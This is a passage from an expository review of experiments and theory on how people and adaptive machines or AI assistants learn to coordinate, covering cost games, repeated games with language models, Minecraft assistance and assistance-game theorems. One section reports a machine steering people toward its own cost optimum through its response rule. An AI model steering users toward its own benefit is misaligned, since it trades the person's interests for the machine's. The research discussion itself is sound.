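Pairing a person with a machine lets experimenters control how one partner learns, which they can't do when both partners are people. They can make the machine adapt quickly or slowly, keep everything else the same, and see whether the person gets a better outcome. They can also check whether people treat a machine the way they treat another person.

### A machine that follows quickly or slowly

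Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had people play a game by moving a cursor from side to side. A bar on the screen showed the person's current cost, and their only instruction was to keep it as small as possible. The cost depended on the cursor's position, *h*, and on a number *m* that the machine chose and the person couldn't see. The machine had its own cost to minimise:

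person's cost = ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − (1/3)*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125

machine's cost = ½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*

This game shows that how fast a partner adapts can change where a pair ends up. It isn't a coordination game, though, because it has only one Nash equilibrium and the two costs partly conflict.

For any cursor position, the machine's cost was lowest when *m* equaled *h*, so each update moved *m* toward *h* by a fraction α of the gap between them. With α at 1 the machine copied the cursor immediately, with α at 0.003 it closed 0.3% of the gap per update, and with α at 0 it didn't move.

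At the Nash equilibrium both numbers are −0.2 and the person's cost is 0.144. If the person then moves the cursor to 0.2, the cost rises to 0.224 before the machine reacts and drops to 0.080 once the machine has followed to 0.2. A leader in a stag hunt faces the same problem. If the machine is slow, the person sees the bar grow and has a reason to turn back. If it copies the cursor immediately, the bar shrinks throughout the move from −0.2 to 0.2, and the person never has to accept a loss.

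Game theorists call the outcome at 0.2 a human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. It is the best a leader can do when the follower always plays its best response. The person doesn't need to know that they are leading, or even that there is another player.

Twenty people recruited online played two 40-second trials at each of seven speeds, in random order. Their typical choices moved from the Nash equilibrium at the slowest speed to the human-led outcome at the fastest. The machine's cost is 0.020 at both outcomes, so the person gained without making the machine worse off.

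The design partly determined the result at the slowest speed, because the experimenters fixed the machine at −0.2, where anyone who minimises the bar will also choose −0.2. The gradual shift across the other speeds is more informative. The sample was also small, so people may have missed an equilibrium by a modest amount even where Chasnov and colleagues report no significant difference from it.

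Two people don't usually follow each other this readily. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had people play the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game by moving their hands. Pairs mostly ended up at Nash equilibria, but people who played both roles, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions. In this respect, a machine that copies the cursor immediately is more like the player's other hand than like another person.

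### A machine that steers

Chasnov and colleagues also tested machines that adjusted how they responded to the cursor. These machines followed a rule such as *m* = *L* × *h* and changed the slope *L* between trials.

In one experiment, the machine shifted its rule slightly between two trials, measured how far the person's choice moved, and then picked the slope for its rule that would be best for it if the person kept responding that way. After ten rounds, the outcome had moved toward a point where each side correctly estimates the other's response. The machine's slopes changed significantly but people's actions did not, and the change favoured the person.

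In another experiment, the machine tried slightly different slopes and kept moving toward those that lowered its own cost. It had no model of the person's goal, but people still ended up close to *h* = 0, where the machine's cost is lowest.

Under the cost formulas, when the machine moves 5/11 as far as the cursor, the person's bar is smallest at exactly *h* = 0. People were still making the best choice available, but the machine's rule determined which choice that was. The table gives the costs that the formulas imply for each predicted outcome.

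| Outcome | *h* | *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led outcome | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Both estimates correct | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

People do worse when the machine steers them to its own optimum than when it copies them, but better than they would at the Nash equilibrium. Whether steering helps or hurts them therefore depends on what would have happened otherwise.

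The first three outcomes are also worse for both sides than setting *h* to 0.1 and *m* to 0.2, which would give the person a cost of 0.058 and the machine a cost of 0.010. A person and a machine can each respond perfectly to the other and still miss an outcome that would be better for both.

### Showing people more of their costs

In these experiments, people saw only their current cost. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more information would help. In the main version of the game, people moved a cursor in two dimensions for 25 seconds at a time. Thirty people saw a circle that shrank as their cost fell. Another 30 saw a grid of 49 dots around the cursor, which were lighter where the cost was lower.

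People who saw the circle behaved much as people had in the earlier experiment. They stayed near the Nash equilibrium when α was 0.001, ended up about halfway to the human-led outcome when α was 0.01, and came close to the human-led outcome when α was 0.1.

The map moved people's choices back toward the Nash equilibrium, and at the middle speed their costs also went up. The map accurately showed what each nearby position would cost if the AI stayed where it was. In the one-dimensional game, such a map would show a person at the human-led outcome that moving left lowers their cost, which is true only until the AI follows them. A payoff table for the stag hunt can mislead in the same way, because it doesn't show how the partner will respond in the next round.

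The AI may also have adapted at different speeds for the two groups, however. Isa and colleagues recorded 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the map. If the AI updated once per sample, as their published algorithm implies, it adapted two and a half times more slowly for people with the map. That alone would have pushed those people toward the Nash equilibrium at the middle speeds.

Under the same assumption of 60 updates a second, an AI with α at 0.01 closes half the gap in a little over one second. Even that delay apparently kept people from getting the full benefit of leading. People who wait hours or days for a partner to respond face a much harder version of this problem, though they also have longer to think.

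### Repeated games before language models

Researchers had earlier paired people with learning algorithms in games with a few discrete choices. This was difficult because most algorithms needed hundreds or thousands of rounds to learn to cooperate, and people won't play that long. *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) used a faster algorithm called S++. It chooses among ready-made strategies, some that lead and some that follow, and stops considering those that look unpromising.

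The 58 participants, mostly graduate students and postdocs, each played four games for at least 50 rounds. They had a different partner in each game and didn't know whether it was a person or a program. In all four games the players' interests partly conflicted, but both could do well over time if they compromised.

Human pairs often failed to find these compromises, and their earnings didn't consistently rise over the 50 rounds. When S++ played against itself, earnings rose in every game and were higher overall than those of human pairs. But when S++ played with people, it earned only about as much as people did with each other.

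S++ also had trouble in the game of chicken, where each player wants the other to back down. It began with moves meant to force its partner to yield, and two copies playing each other sometimes took more than 50 rounds to settle on the compromise.

People and machines seem to cooperate more when the machine can send messages. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites a 2018 finding by Crandall and colleagues that ready-made messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and machines, bringing it to about the level of human pairs.

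People may also try to teach a machine they believe can learn. *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making* describes an experiment in which people played a stag hunt on a board with computer agents. Some agents learned from rewards and costs, while others followed a fixed strategy, such as always hunting hares. When the agent could learn, people took longer over their moves and, in games they lost, took longer routes across the board. The researchers suggest that the players may have been trying to guide the agent toward the stag. But the players might also have hesitated because a learning agent is harder to predict.

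### Playing with language models

A language model can follow the rules of a game and keep track of earlier rounds without any training on that game. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) first tested GPT-4, a 2023 model, against simple programs. One of their games was a battle of the sexes in which matching pays one player 10 and the other 7, and a mismatch pays nothing. Players who alternate between the two ways of matching earn an average of 8.5 each per round.

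GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite even when its partner alternated between the two options, so they matched only half the time. It did this even though it could predict the alternation. When the researchers asked it for the partner's next move, it was right from the fifth round on, or from the third when they presented the game as one between two other players.

The researchers therefore changed the prompt so that GPT-4 had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. With this change, it took turns from the fifth round on.

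They then had 195 people play ten rounds of this game and ten of a prisoner's dilemma with either the ordinary version or the predicting version. In the battle of the sexes, people with the predicting partner matched more often and earned about 0.74 points more per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two sides cooperated slightly more often, but people's earnings hardly differed.

The people in the two groups faced the same payoffs, so the machine was part of what limited them. Someone whose partner always plays its favourite option can earn 7 by going along with it or 0 by not doing so. They can't get the 8.5 that comes from taking turns, however well they learn. Most fixed human pairs in Hong Kong learned to take turns without talking, but they had 60 rounds rather than ten.

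#### Cooperation with a newer model

Anwar and Georgalos studied GPT-5.2, a partner that was much easier to cooperate with. In their experiment, 234 students played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with either GPT-5.2 or another student. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted about five rounds on average.

In each round, both players earned 30 if they cooperated and 17 if they defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 37 and left the other with nothing. Like other long repeated prisoner's dilemmas, this one resembles a stag hunt if each player chooses between always defecting and cooperating until the other defects. Over five rounds, two cooperators earn 150 each and two defectors earn 85 each. A defector paired with a cooperator earns 105, and the cooperator earns 68. The basin of attraction of cooperation is therefore 45 / (45 +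 17), or about 0.73. This means that cooperating is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is more than about 27% likely to reciprocate.

The AI nearly always cooperated in the first round and then mostly played tit-for-tat, copying its partner's last move. Yet people who couldn't chat with it cooperated in only 49% of rounds. The table shows how often both sides cooperated.

| Partner and chat | First three games | Last three games |
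|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 34% | 52% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 79% | 83% |
| AI, chat before every round | 83% | 82% |
| Another student, chat before every round | 65% | 70% |

A single conversation helped far more than playing several games. People without chat improved from game to game, but they still did far worse than people who had talked to the AI before their first choice. The improvement came mostly from the people, since they faced a fresh copy of the AI in every game, though the later games were also shorter, which gave cooperation less time to break down.

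Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of the people without chat always defected. These people earned about 105 per game against a tit-for-tat partner instead of 150. They could see that the AI started by cooperating, but they never saw what would happen if they cooperated too. Similarly, the blue senders who kept choosing Out never learned that receivers had improved.

People also used different strategies with the AI than with another student. When they could chat before every round, about 40% of those with a human partner played tit-for-tat, while about 40% of those with the AI cooperated unconditionally. But the two strategies differ only after a partner defects, and cooperation broke down in so few of these games that it is hard to tell them apart.

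The comparisons have some weaknesses. The students without chat and those with human partners were in Birmingham, while the others were in Lancaster. Before each round, students could chat with the AI for up to two minutes, but with each other for only up to 40 seconds. No human pairs played without chat, so the experiment can't show whether a silent machine is harder to cooperate with than a silent person.

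#### Does it matter that the partner is a machine?

In a large online experiment, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people coordinated and cooperated less when ChatGPT made their partner's decisions. They were also less trusting and less fair, even though their choices still affected another person.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Groups of three people and one program contributed to a common pool for ten rounds. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was a human and others that it was an AI. Cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on the label. But participants saw only anonymous feedback about the whole group, so they couldn't blame the machine in particular for a bad result.

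These experiments used different games and gave people different information, so the results may not conflict. People may be more wary of a machine at first and less so once it talks to them or behaves well. In the prisoner's dilemma with chat, students cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with each other, but that gap was no longer statistically clear in the last three games.

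The machine can also change when a new model replaces the old one. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models in several games, including two stag hunts, and found that cooperation differed between providers and between generations of models. A person who has learned to work with one model may therefore have to start again with its successor, which people seldom have to do with a colleague.

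### Simulated people are not people

Some research on humans and AI involves no human participants. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates games between ordinary learning algorithms and "human" players that weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge probabilities, as people do in experiments on risk. The researchers say they are not trying to predict how people and AI systems will behave together, so their results don't show whether real pairs coordinate.

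Simulations can still suggest why learning helps or hurts. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulates two reinforcement learners who play a stag hunt without knowing the payoffs. Because they start by choosing at random, they both choose stag in only a quarter of early rounds, while choosing hare always earns a reward. As a result, fast learners end up choosing stag together only half the time, even when its payoff is four times that of hare.

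When both learners adjusted a tenth as much after each round, this rose to about 90%. Occasional mistakes also helped, most when each learner chose the wrong action 20% to 30% of the time.

In the simulation, neither partner leads, and slow learning helps by keeping them from giving up on the stag before they have caught one together. Hyndman and colleagues found that slow learners were the main reason why teaching failed, but in their experiment one partner was already playing the better action, so slow learning delayed the other's response. The simulated learners could also play up to 100,000 rounds, which gave them much more time to recover from a slow start than any human pair has.

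### Building a house with an assistant

The machines so far have had their own costs or payoffs. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested an assistant whose only goal was to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. In this assistance game, only the person could see a blueprint of the finished house. The assistant had to infer from the person's actions which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses to build.

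Sixteen people each built the same house five times, the first time for practice. They then built it once alone, once with the AssistanceZero assistant, once with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and once with a human expert. The order of these four varied from person to person, and nobody knew which assistant they had.

People needed significantly fewer actions to build the house with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

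#### Did the people change?

We can't tell from this study, because its design deliberately removes the effect of learning. People get faster when they build the same house repeatedly, so the researchers balanced the order of the assistants to avoid favouring any one of them. This is the right way to compare assistants, but it averages out any change in the people. Each person also built only one house with each assistant, so they never returned to an assistant with a better idea of how to use it.

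When a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, the AssistanceZero assistant often removed the others itself, which impressed participants. Someone who noticed this could save work by correcting a single block and leaving the rest to the assistant. They might also start with the parts of the house that reveal the most about its shape. To find out whether people learn to do this, researchers would need to have them build several different houses with the same assistant and see whether they make fewer corrections and change the order in which they build.

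The assistant's training didn't prepare it for a partner who improves in this way. It trained with a simulated builder that was based on 18 recorded sessions by five people and didn't change how it played during training.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried simulated builders that learned to maximise the reward. These completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. The simulated builders were poor at predicting what people would do next, and assistants trained with them did worst when paired with other simulated builders. People were slower partly because they had to use a mouse and keyboard, but they also didn't build the way an optimal player would, even though they knew exactly which house they wanted.

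The assistant did most of the adapting that the researchers could observe within a single house. This is useful evidence that an assistant can help people who haven't learned to work with it, but not a good measure of how much better the two could do after the person had learned.

### What months of use can show

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. People may use the same assistant for months, which gives them far more time to find a better way to work with it. Records of such use could show whether their results improve, but a rising success rate can have several causes.

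The first problem is that people who get poor results tend to stop using a tool. Suppose 100 people start using an assistant. It succeeds on 60% of tasks for half of them and 40% for the other half, so the average is 50%. Six months later, 45 people from the more successful half are still using it, but only 15 from the other half. The average among the remaining users is now 55%, although nobody has improved.

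Following the same people over time avoids this mistake, but others remain. The people who stay may be those who were learning fastest, so their progress would overstate what a typical person can expect. The developer may have replaced the model in the meantime. Users may also have stopped giving the assistant difficult tasks, which can be a sensible thing to learn, but it raises the success rate without making the pair better at those tasks.

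A company could separate most of these effects by giving a random half of its staff an assistant now and the other half the same assistant six months later. When the second half gets access, the company could ask everyone to do the same tasks with the same version. If it tested everyone originally assigned, including those who had stopped using the tool, any difference would come from earlier access, not from who chose to continue.

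#### Separating the person's learning from the machine's

The same problem arises with exoskeletons, powered frames that help people move. A walker may use less energy after several sessions because they have learned to let the device help, because the device has tuned itself to them, or both. To separate the two effects, researchers can test beginners and practised wearers on both standard and individually tuned settings. The difference between the two groups on the standard settings is the effect of practice alone. If tuning helps practised wearers more than beginners, practice and tuning also reinforce each other.

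*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* used a related design for a robot that assists wrist movements. Twenty people alternated between one minute without help and two minutes with it, for ten trials. While helping, the robot estimated what the person was trying to minimise. For a typical participant, these estimates settled in about 20 seconds.

Comparing the first and last unassisted trials shows how much people improved at the task itself. It doesn't measure skills that are useful only with the robot, such as knowing when to relax and let it take over. Those skills would appear in the assisted trials, where measured coordination between person and robot did improve from one trial to the next. But the robot was adapting in those trials too. To isolate the person's contribution, researchers would have to freeze the robot's settings and have people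 continue practising.

#### Getting better is not the same as reaching the best

Even if researchers could show that people themselves had improved, those people might not have found the best way to work with the machine. Suppose a pair in the minimum-effort game moves from effort 2 to effort 4 and stays there, which raises each partner's earnings from $0.80 to $1.00 a round. A graph of these earnings would look like successful learning, and someone who didn't know the payoff rule couldn't tell that each partner could earn another 30 cents a round.

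People who use an assistant are usually in that position, and so are the researchers who study them. Someone who always writes one-line instructions may just get better at writing them. If they try one long instruction, they may write it badly, or the assistant may have adapted to short ones, so the result may not show what the assistant could do with more detail. To find out, researchers would have to switch some pairs to a different way of working, give the person and the assistant time to adjust, and compare their results with those of pairs that didn't switch.

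## What theories of AI assistance assume about the human learner

Designers of an AI assistant have to assume something about how its user will behave, because the right help depends on what the user will do. Laidlaw and colleagues computed their assistant's policy as the best response to a simulated builder with a fixed strategy. Other theories make the much stronger assumption that the person will play their half of the pair's best joint strategy.

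### A goal that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the model behind most of this work. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences. The human knows these preferences, but the robot knows only how likely each possibility is. These games are now usually called assistance games.

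The model's solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that earns the highest expected total reward. In one example, a human makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and then the robot makes many more. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that sees two paperclips learns only that the human prefers paperclips, perhaps strongly. If it considered all preferences equally likely beforehand, it will make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot will infer that they value both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore loses 0.04 on their own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

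The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach, even though the model has no separate reward for teaching. But both players must also interpret the situation the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish finding the optimal pair of policies from "solving" the game, because real players also face coordination problems and strategic uncertainty. The optimal pair is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly beforehand. If several pairs are equally good, the players must also settle on the same one, a problem the paper leaves for later work.

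### Do people teach as the theory expects?

A robot that expects to be taught can badly misinterpret someone who isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that watches a person walk to learn whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't thinking about the robot is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who wants to teach the robot always takes the grass.

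Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one half that grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A "literal" robot, which assumes that the person is just walking, lowers that probability to one third. A robot that expects the person to be teaching it concludes that grass is forbidden. If the person took the pavement for no particular reason, this second robot may now be certain that grass is forbidden when it is allowed.

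Milli and Dragan prove that expecting teaching from someone who isn't teaching is always at least as bad as failing to expect it from someone who is. The literal robot, which doesn't expect teaching, is by definition the best partner for a person who isn't teaching, so replacing it with a robot that expects teaching can't help. If the person instead starts to teach the literal robot, the pair does at least as well as before, since Milli and Dragan assume that teaching is an improvement.

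They then tested the robots on routes that 60 people had taken through small grids, where stepping on tiles of some colours lost points. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their route. The literal robot inferred the penalties slightly more accurately even from these participants, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach. Letting the robot estimate how much each person taught didn't solve the problem.

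Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend robots that expect people to teach them. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, A or B. The person's next block has to go at the side if they want A, but can go at the side or on top if they want B. Suppose a literal robot, which doesn't expect teaching, starts with a 30% probability that the person wants A. Seeing a block go at the side raises this to only 46%, so the robot builds B. It would also build B if the block went on top, so the person can't get A.

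A robot that expects teaching treats a block at the side as a request for A and a block on top as a request for B. If people want A 30% of the time, the example implies these success rates:

| | Person isn't teaching | Person is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 70% | 70% |
| Robot that expects teaching | 65% | 100% |

By these figures, expecting teaching is worthwhile if more than one person in seven teaches. That seems a low threshold, but it assumes that those who teach do so exactly as the robot's model predicts. Milli and Dragan's participants were trying to teach, and their behavior still didn't quite match the model's predictions. People could learn how a particular robot interprets their actions if they used it for long enough, but neither paper tests that.

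### Learning to work together over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask whether a human and an assistant can do nearly as well as the best pair of policies without agreeing on those policies first. Their game lasts *T* rounds. In each round, the human sees what they want this time and takes an action, such as sending a request. The assistant sees the request but not the preference, and responds. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The human can work out what every other request and response would have earned, whereas the assistant learns only what its own response earned.

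External regret is too weak a standard here. It measures what one player could have gained by changing only their own policy, so two partners at an inefficient equilibrium have none. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use assistance regret instead:

assistance regret = *α* × (total reward of the best joint policy) − (total reward the pair earned)

If *α* were 1, this would compare the pair with the best joint policy. The theorems set *α* to 1 − 1/*e*, about 0.63, so they guarantee that in the long run the pair earns at least 63% of what the best joint policy would have earned.

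#### Where the 63% comes from

With 10 possible preferences, 10 requests and 10 responses, there are 10²⁰ joint policies, too many to check one by one. A standard shortcut builds the assistant's set of responses one at a time, always adding the response that helps most. If the human has *k* different requests, and these serve only as signals, the assistant can use at most *k* different responses. Each addition closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap to the best possible set, so after *k* additions at most (1 − 1/*k*)*ᵏ* of the gap remains. This limit is 25% for two requests and approaches 1/*e*, or about 37%, as *k* grows.

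The algorithm in the paper is more elaborate, but it also relies on each extra response adding less when the assistant already has many good ones. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in general, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. In a small game, a planner could find the best joint policy by checking every one.

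#### What each partner has to do

Before each round, the human looks back at all their earlier preferences and computes a joint plan that would have worked well for them. The plan specifies which request the human sends for each preference and how the assistant responds to each request. The human then follows their half of the plan as if the assistant were already following the other half. Their choices don't depend on how the assistant has actually responded or on what the pair has earned so far.

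The human must also change plans rarely. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of actions, the planning algorithm changes its plan at most about √*T* times in *T* rounds, or about 30 times in 1,000 rounds.

The assistant's job is simpler. It runs a separate learning algorithm for each request, and each algorithm adjusts its response based on the rewards that followed that request. The algorithms only need to keep up when the best response occasionally changes, which many existing ones can do. The assistant doesn't need to know anything about the human's preferences or plan.

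This division of labour determines the speed of learning. If the target moves *p* times, a good tracking algorithm loses about √(*T* × *p*) in total compared with one given the target in every round. When *p* is about √*T*, the total loss is about *T*^(3/4), or *T*^(−1/4) per round, so the pair needs 16 times as many rounds to halve the loss per round.

Partners learn faster if they agree on a code beforehand. The code consists of a random sequence of requests that means "a new plan follows" and a way to spell out the assistant's half of any plan. With two requests, two responses and 1,000 rounds, the sequence takes 20 requests and the plan takes two more. The assistant then doesn't have to find the new plan by trial and error. This reduces the total loss over *T* rounds to about √*T*, which no algorithm can improve on by much, and means that quadrupling the number of rounds halves the loss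 per round.

People and language models already share natural language, a much better code than 20 meaningless requests, which nobody would send an assistant. Someone can change the assistant's policy in one message by writing "from now on, when I send rough notes, turn them into a full draft", but they still have to know to ask for this policy.

### A trap for two good learners

Suppose a person can send a familiar request, which earns 0.8 whatever the assistant does, or a new one, which earns 1 if the assistant responds correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The assistant has never received the new request and would respond to it incorrectly. A person who chooses based only on the assistant's current behavior will send the familiar request every time, so the assistant will never get evidence that its response to the new one is wrong.

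Neither of them has any external regret. The person would earn less by sending the new request to this assistant, and the assistant can't earn more by changing its response to a request it never receives. Yet they earn 0.8 a round, 0.2 less than they would under the best joint policy, which earns 1. The 63% guarantee allows this, because 0.8 is more than 63% of 1. If the familiar request earned only 0.5, a pair that never left it would violate the guarantee.

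A person who followed the theorem's algorithm would escape anyway. The game has so few joint policies that the planner would soon settle on the best one, in which the person sends the new request and the assistant responds correctly. The person would then keep sending the request despite repeated failures, and the assistant would try other responses until one worked.

If the assistant has 20 possible responses to a new request and tries the others in random order after the first one fails, it will fail ten times on average before it finds the right one. The pair loses 8 points in those rounds compared with using the familiar request, and needs 40 successful rounds to recover them. The person's payoffs are those of the 1,000/800 stag hunt divided by 1,000. The assistant is an easier partner than another stag hunter because it risks nothing by changing its response.

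The learning models that economists fitted to people's choices predict that the person would be slow to adopt the new request. Even a learner who gives full weight to missed payoffs has no reason to switch, because the new request would have earned nothing. If the person instead tries it at random once every 20 rounds, the ten failures take about 200 rounds. A person who weighs all their experience equally then needs more than 40 successes before the new request looks better than 0.8, which takes another 800 rounds or so. Someone who gives more weight to recent results would switch sooner.

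As in a self-confirming equilibrium, the partners see no evidence that they could do better. The person is right that the new request would fail today, but wrongly assumes that it would keep failing.

### How the assumptions compare with the evidence

The theorem assumes that the human knows what payoff each request could bring if the assistant responded correctly. Participants in most coordination experiments had similar knowledge because the experimenters gave them a payoff table, and fixed pairs often did well with it. People who use an assistant rarely know what it could do if they asked differently, and they may not know what they want.

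Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with help from an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as the neckline or the material, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. All of them asked for examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The study is small and counted any written answer as a preference, but it suggests that many people start without some of the preferences that an assistance game takes as given.

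The theorem assumes a human who isn't discouraged by early losses, which is probably the hardest requirement for real people to meet. In the stag hunt at George Mason University, about half of those who took the risk alone didn't take it again in the next round, and many senders in Fudenberg and Vespa's experiment gave up on the better option almost immediately.

Some people keep trying to teach their partner even when it isn't working. The failed attempts that Hyndman and colleagues observed lasted more than five rounds on average. That would be long enough for an assistant that needs one or two corrections, but not for one that needs ten.

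The evidence gives more support to the idea of a stable human and an adaptive assistant. Selten and Warglien's pairs did better when one partner made most of the changes, and a few of Cochran and Barrett's senders kept their code fixed while the receivers learned it. But the theorem requires the human to keep a choice even when it is failing, and most people in those signalling games kept a choice only while it was working.

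The guarantee also takes many rounds to become useful. The bound on lost reward includes an unspecified constant and a logarithm. Even if we set the constant to 1 and ignore the logarithm, the bound allows a loss of about 0.84 a round after 1,000 rounds of a game with two requests and two responses. The target reward is at most 0.63 a round, so this guarantees nothing. After 10,000 rounds the allowed loss is about 0.44, which leaves a guaranteed reward of 0.19 a round when the best joint policy earns 1. Someone who sends 20 requests every working day would need about two years to reach 10,000 rounds. Most pairs would presumably learn much faster than this worst-case bound, but we can't use the theorem to predict whether a pair will do well within a few hundred rounds, let alone the ten or so of many laboratory games.

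Two other assumptions have less to do with how people learn. One is that the assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas a real assistant may see only that the person has moved on to something else. The other is that the human's preferences don't depend on what the pair has done before. In practice they often do, as when a poor draft leads to a request for corrections. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that if preferences can respond to past play in the most harmful way, a pair with three possible preferences and two requests can lose at least one sixth of a point per round however long it plays. Ordinary requests aren't chosen to do harm, so this may matter little, but the guarantee doesn't cover preferences that depend on past play.

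### What the theorem is good for

The obvious defence of the theorem is that it shows what is achievable and was never meant to describe people. It shows that two separate learners with no common language can get near the best joint policy in a feasible amount of computing time, which one could reasonably have doubted before. The human's half of the method doesn't require any feedback from the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were similarly careful to describe their optimal pair as what perfect coordination would achieve.

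This defence seems right, and the theorem is also useful as design advice. It suggests that the assistant should do most of the adapting while the person's behaviour stays steady, which fits what Chasnov and colleagues found when they paired people with machines that adapted quickly to them. A designer could also have software do part of the human's job by reviewing the person's past requests and suggesting one they haven't tried.

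But the defence also limits what anyone can conclude about a product. A company could build the assistant's half exactly as described and have no guarantee about how well its customers will do. The assistant would respond nearly as well as possible to whatever people asked, but in the trap people would keep making the familiar request forever, and the assistant would keep responding to it perfectly.

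### Assistants for people who are still learning

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, assume instead that the person doesn't yet know what they like. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and learns about an option only by trying it. In the assistive version, the person suggests an option in each round, and the robot either accepts the suggestion or picks a different option. Only the person sees the resulting reward, so the robot has to infer which options are good from what the person suggests next.

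An assistant that takes the person's choices at face value can make things worse. Suppose the person always suggests whatever has worked best so far, and the robot always picks whatever the person has suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the two can get stuck on an inferior option forever. An early run of bad luck with the better option is enough to cause this, because neither tries it again.

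They also show how to avoid this. The robot sometimes tries each option itself, less and less often over time, and otherwise picks the person's most frequent suggestion. As long as the person most often suggests the option with the best average so far, the pair ends up choosing the best option almost all the time. The person doesn't need to explore, persist or plan, because the robot shows them every option often enough.

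Chan and colleagues then trained robots to help several kinds of simulated learner choose among four options for 50 rounds, each with a reward of 0 or 1. The table shows how much the robot changed the total reward.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model of their learning | Robot assumes they already know the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.1 | −4.0 |
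| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | +3.8 | −2.0 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.4 | +1.3 |
| Near-optimal learner | −0.7 | −1.5 |

Four of the five learners did worse with a robot that assumed they already knew what they wanted than with no robot. The best learners were not the easiest to help. A learner who repeats a choice after every success and switches after every failure does rather badly alone, but the robot can infer the last reward exactly from each suggestion. With the right robot, this learner did almost as well as the best learner did alone.

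Real people are probably less transparent. Cochran and Barrett found that people often wait for several failures before they switch, so a repeated choice doesn't always mean that the last one succeeded. A robot with the wrong model of how someone learns can also do harm. The robot trained for the near-optimal learner lowered the score of the learner who switches after every failure by 2.2 points. All the people in these tests were simulated, and Chan and colleagues call for research on how people actually learn in such tasks.

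Chan and colleagues also tested a version in which the robot moved first and could either choose for the person or let them choose. The trained robots typically tried the options on the person's behalf, then let the person choose, and then kept choosing the option the person had picked. A robot trained to help someone who already knew the best option skipped the first step.

Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, paired people with AI agents on a bandit task. The teams could outperform both the person and the agent working alone, but agents that performed better alone didn't always make better teams. People did much better with an agent slightly better than they were, and could do much worse with one that was only as good.

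Later models change what the person knows or reveals. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the assistive bandit to people who avoid risk. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021), people try the items a system recommends but tell it only whether they accept or reject each one. The system finds the best item less efficiently than it could with data on how much people enjoyed each item. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) concludes that a recommender should show people varied items, because their feedback is more informative once they have something to compare.

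*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) describes a robot that estimates how its actions will change what a person believes and plans them to improve the person's understanding. The experiments again used simulated humans. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) uses a simpler model in which people get closer to the truth about a piece of evidence each time the AI shows it to them. This model doesn't require people to know everything at the start, but it still assumes they will learn whatever they see often enough.

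### Assistants that explore, explain or lead

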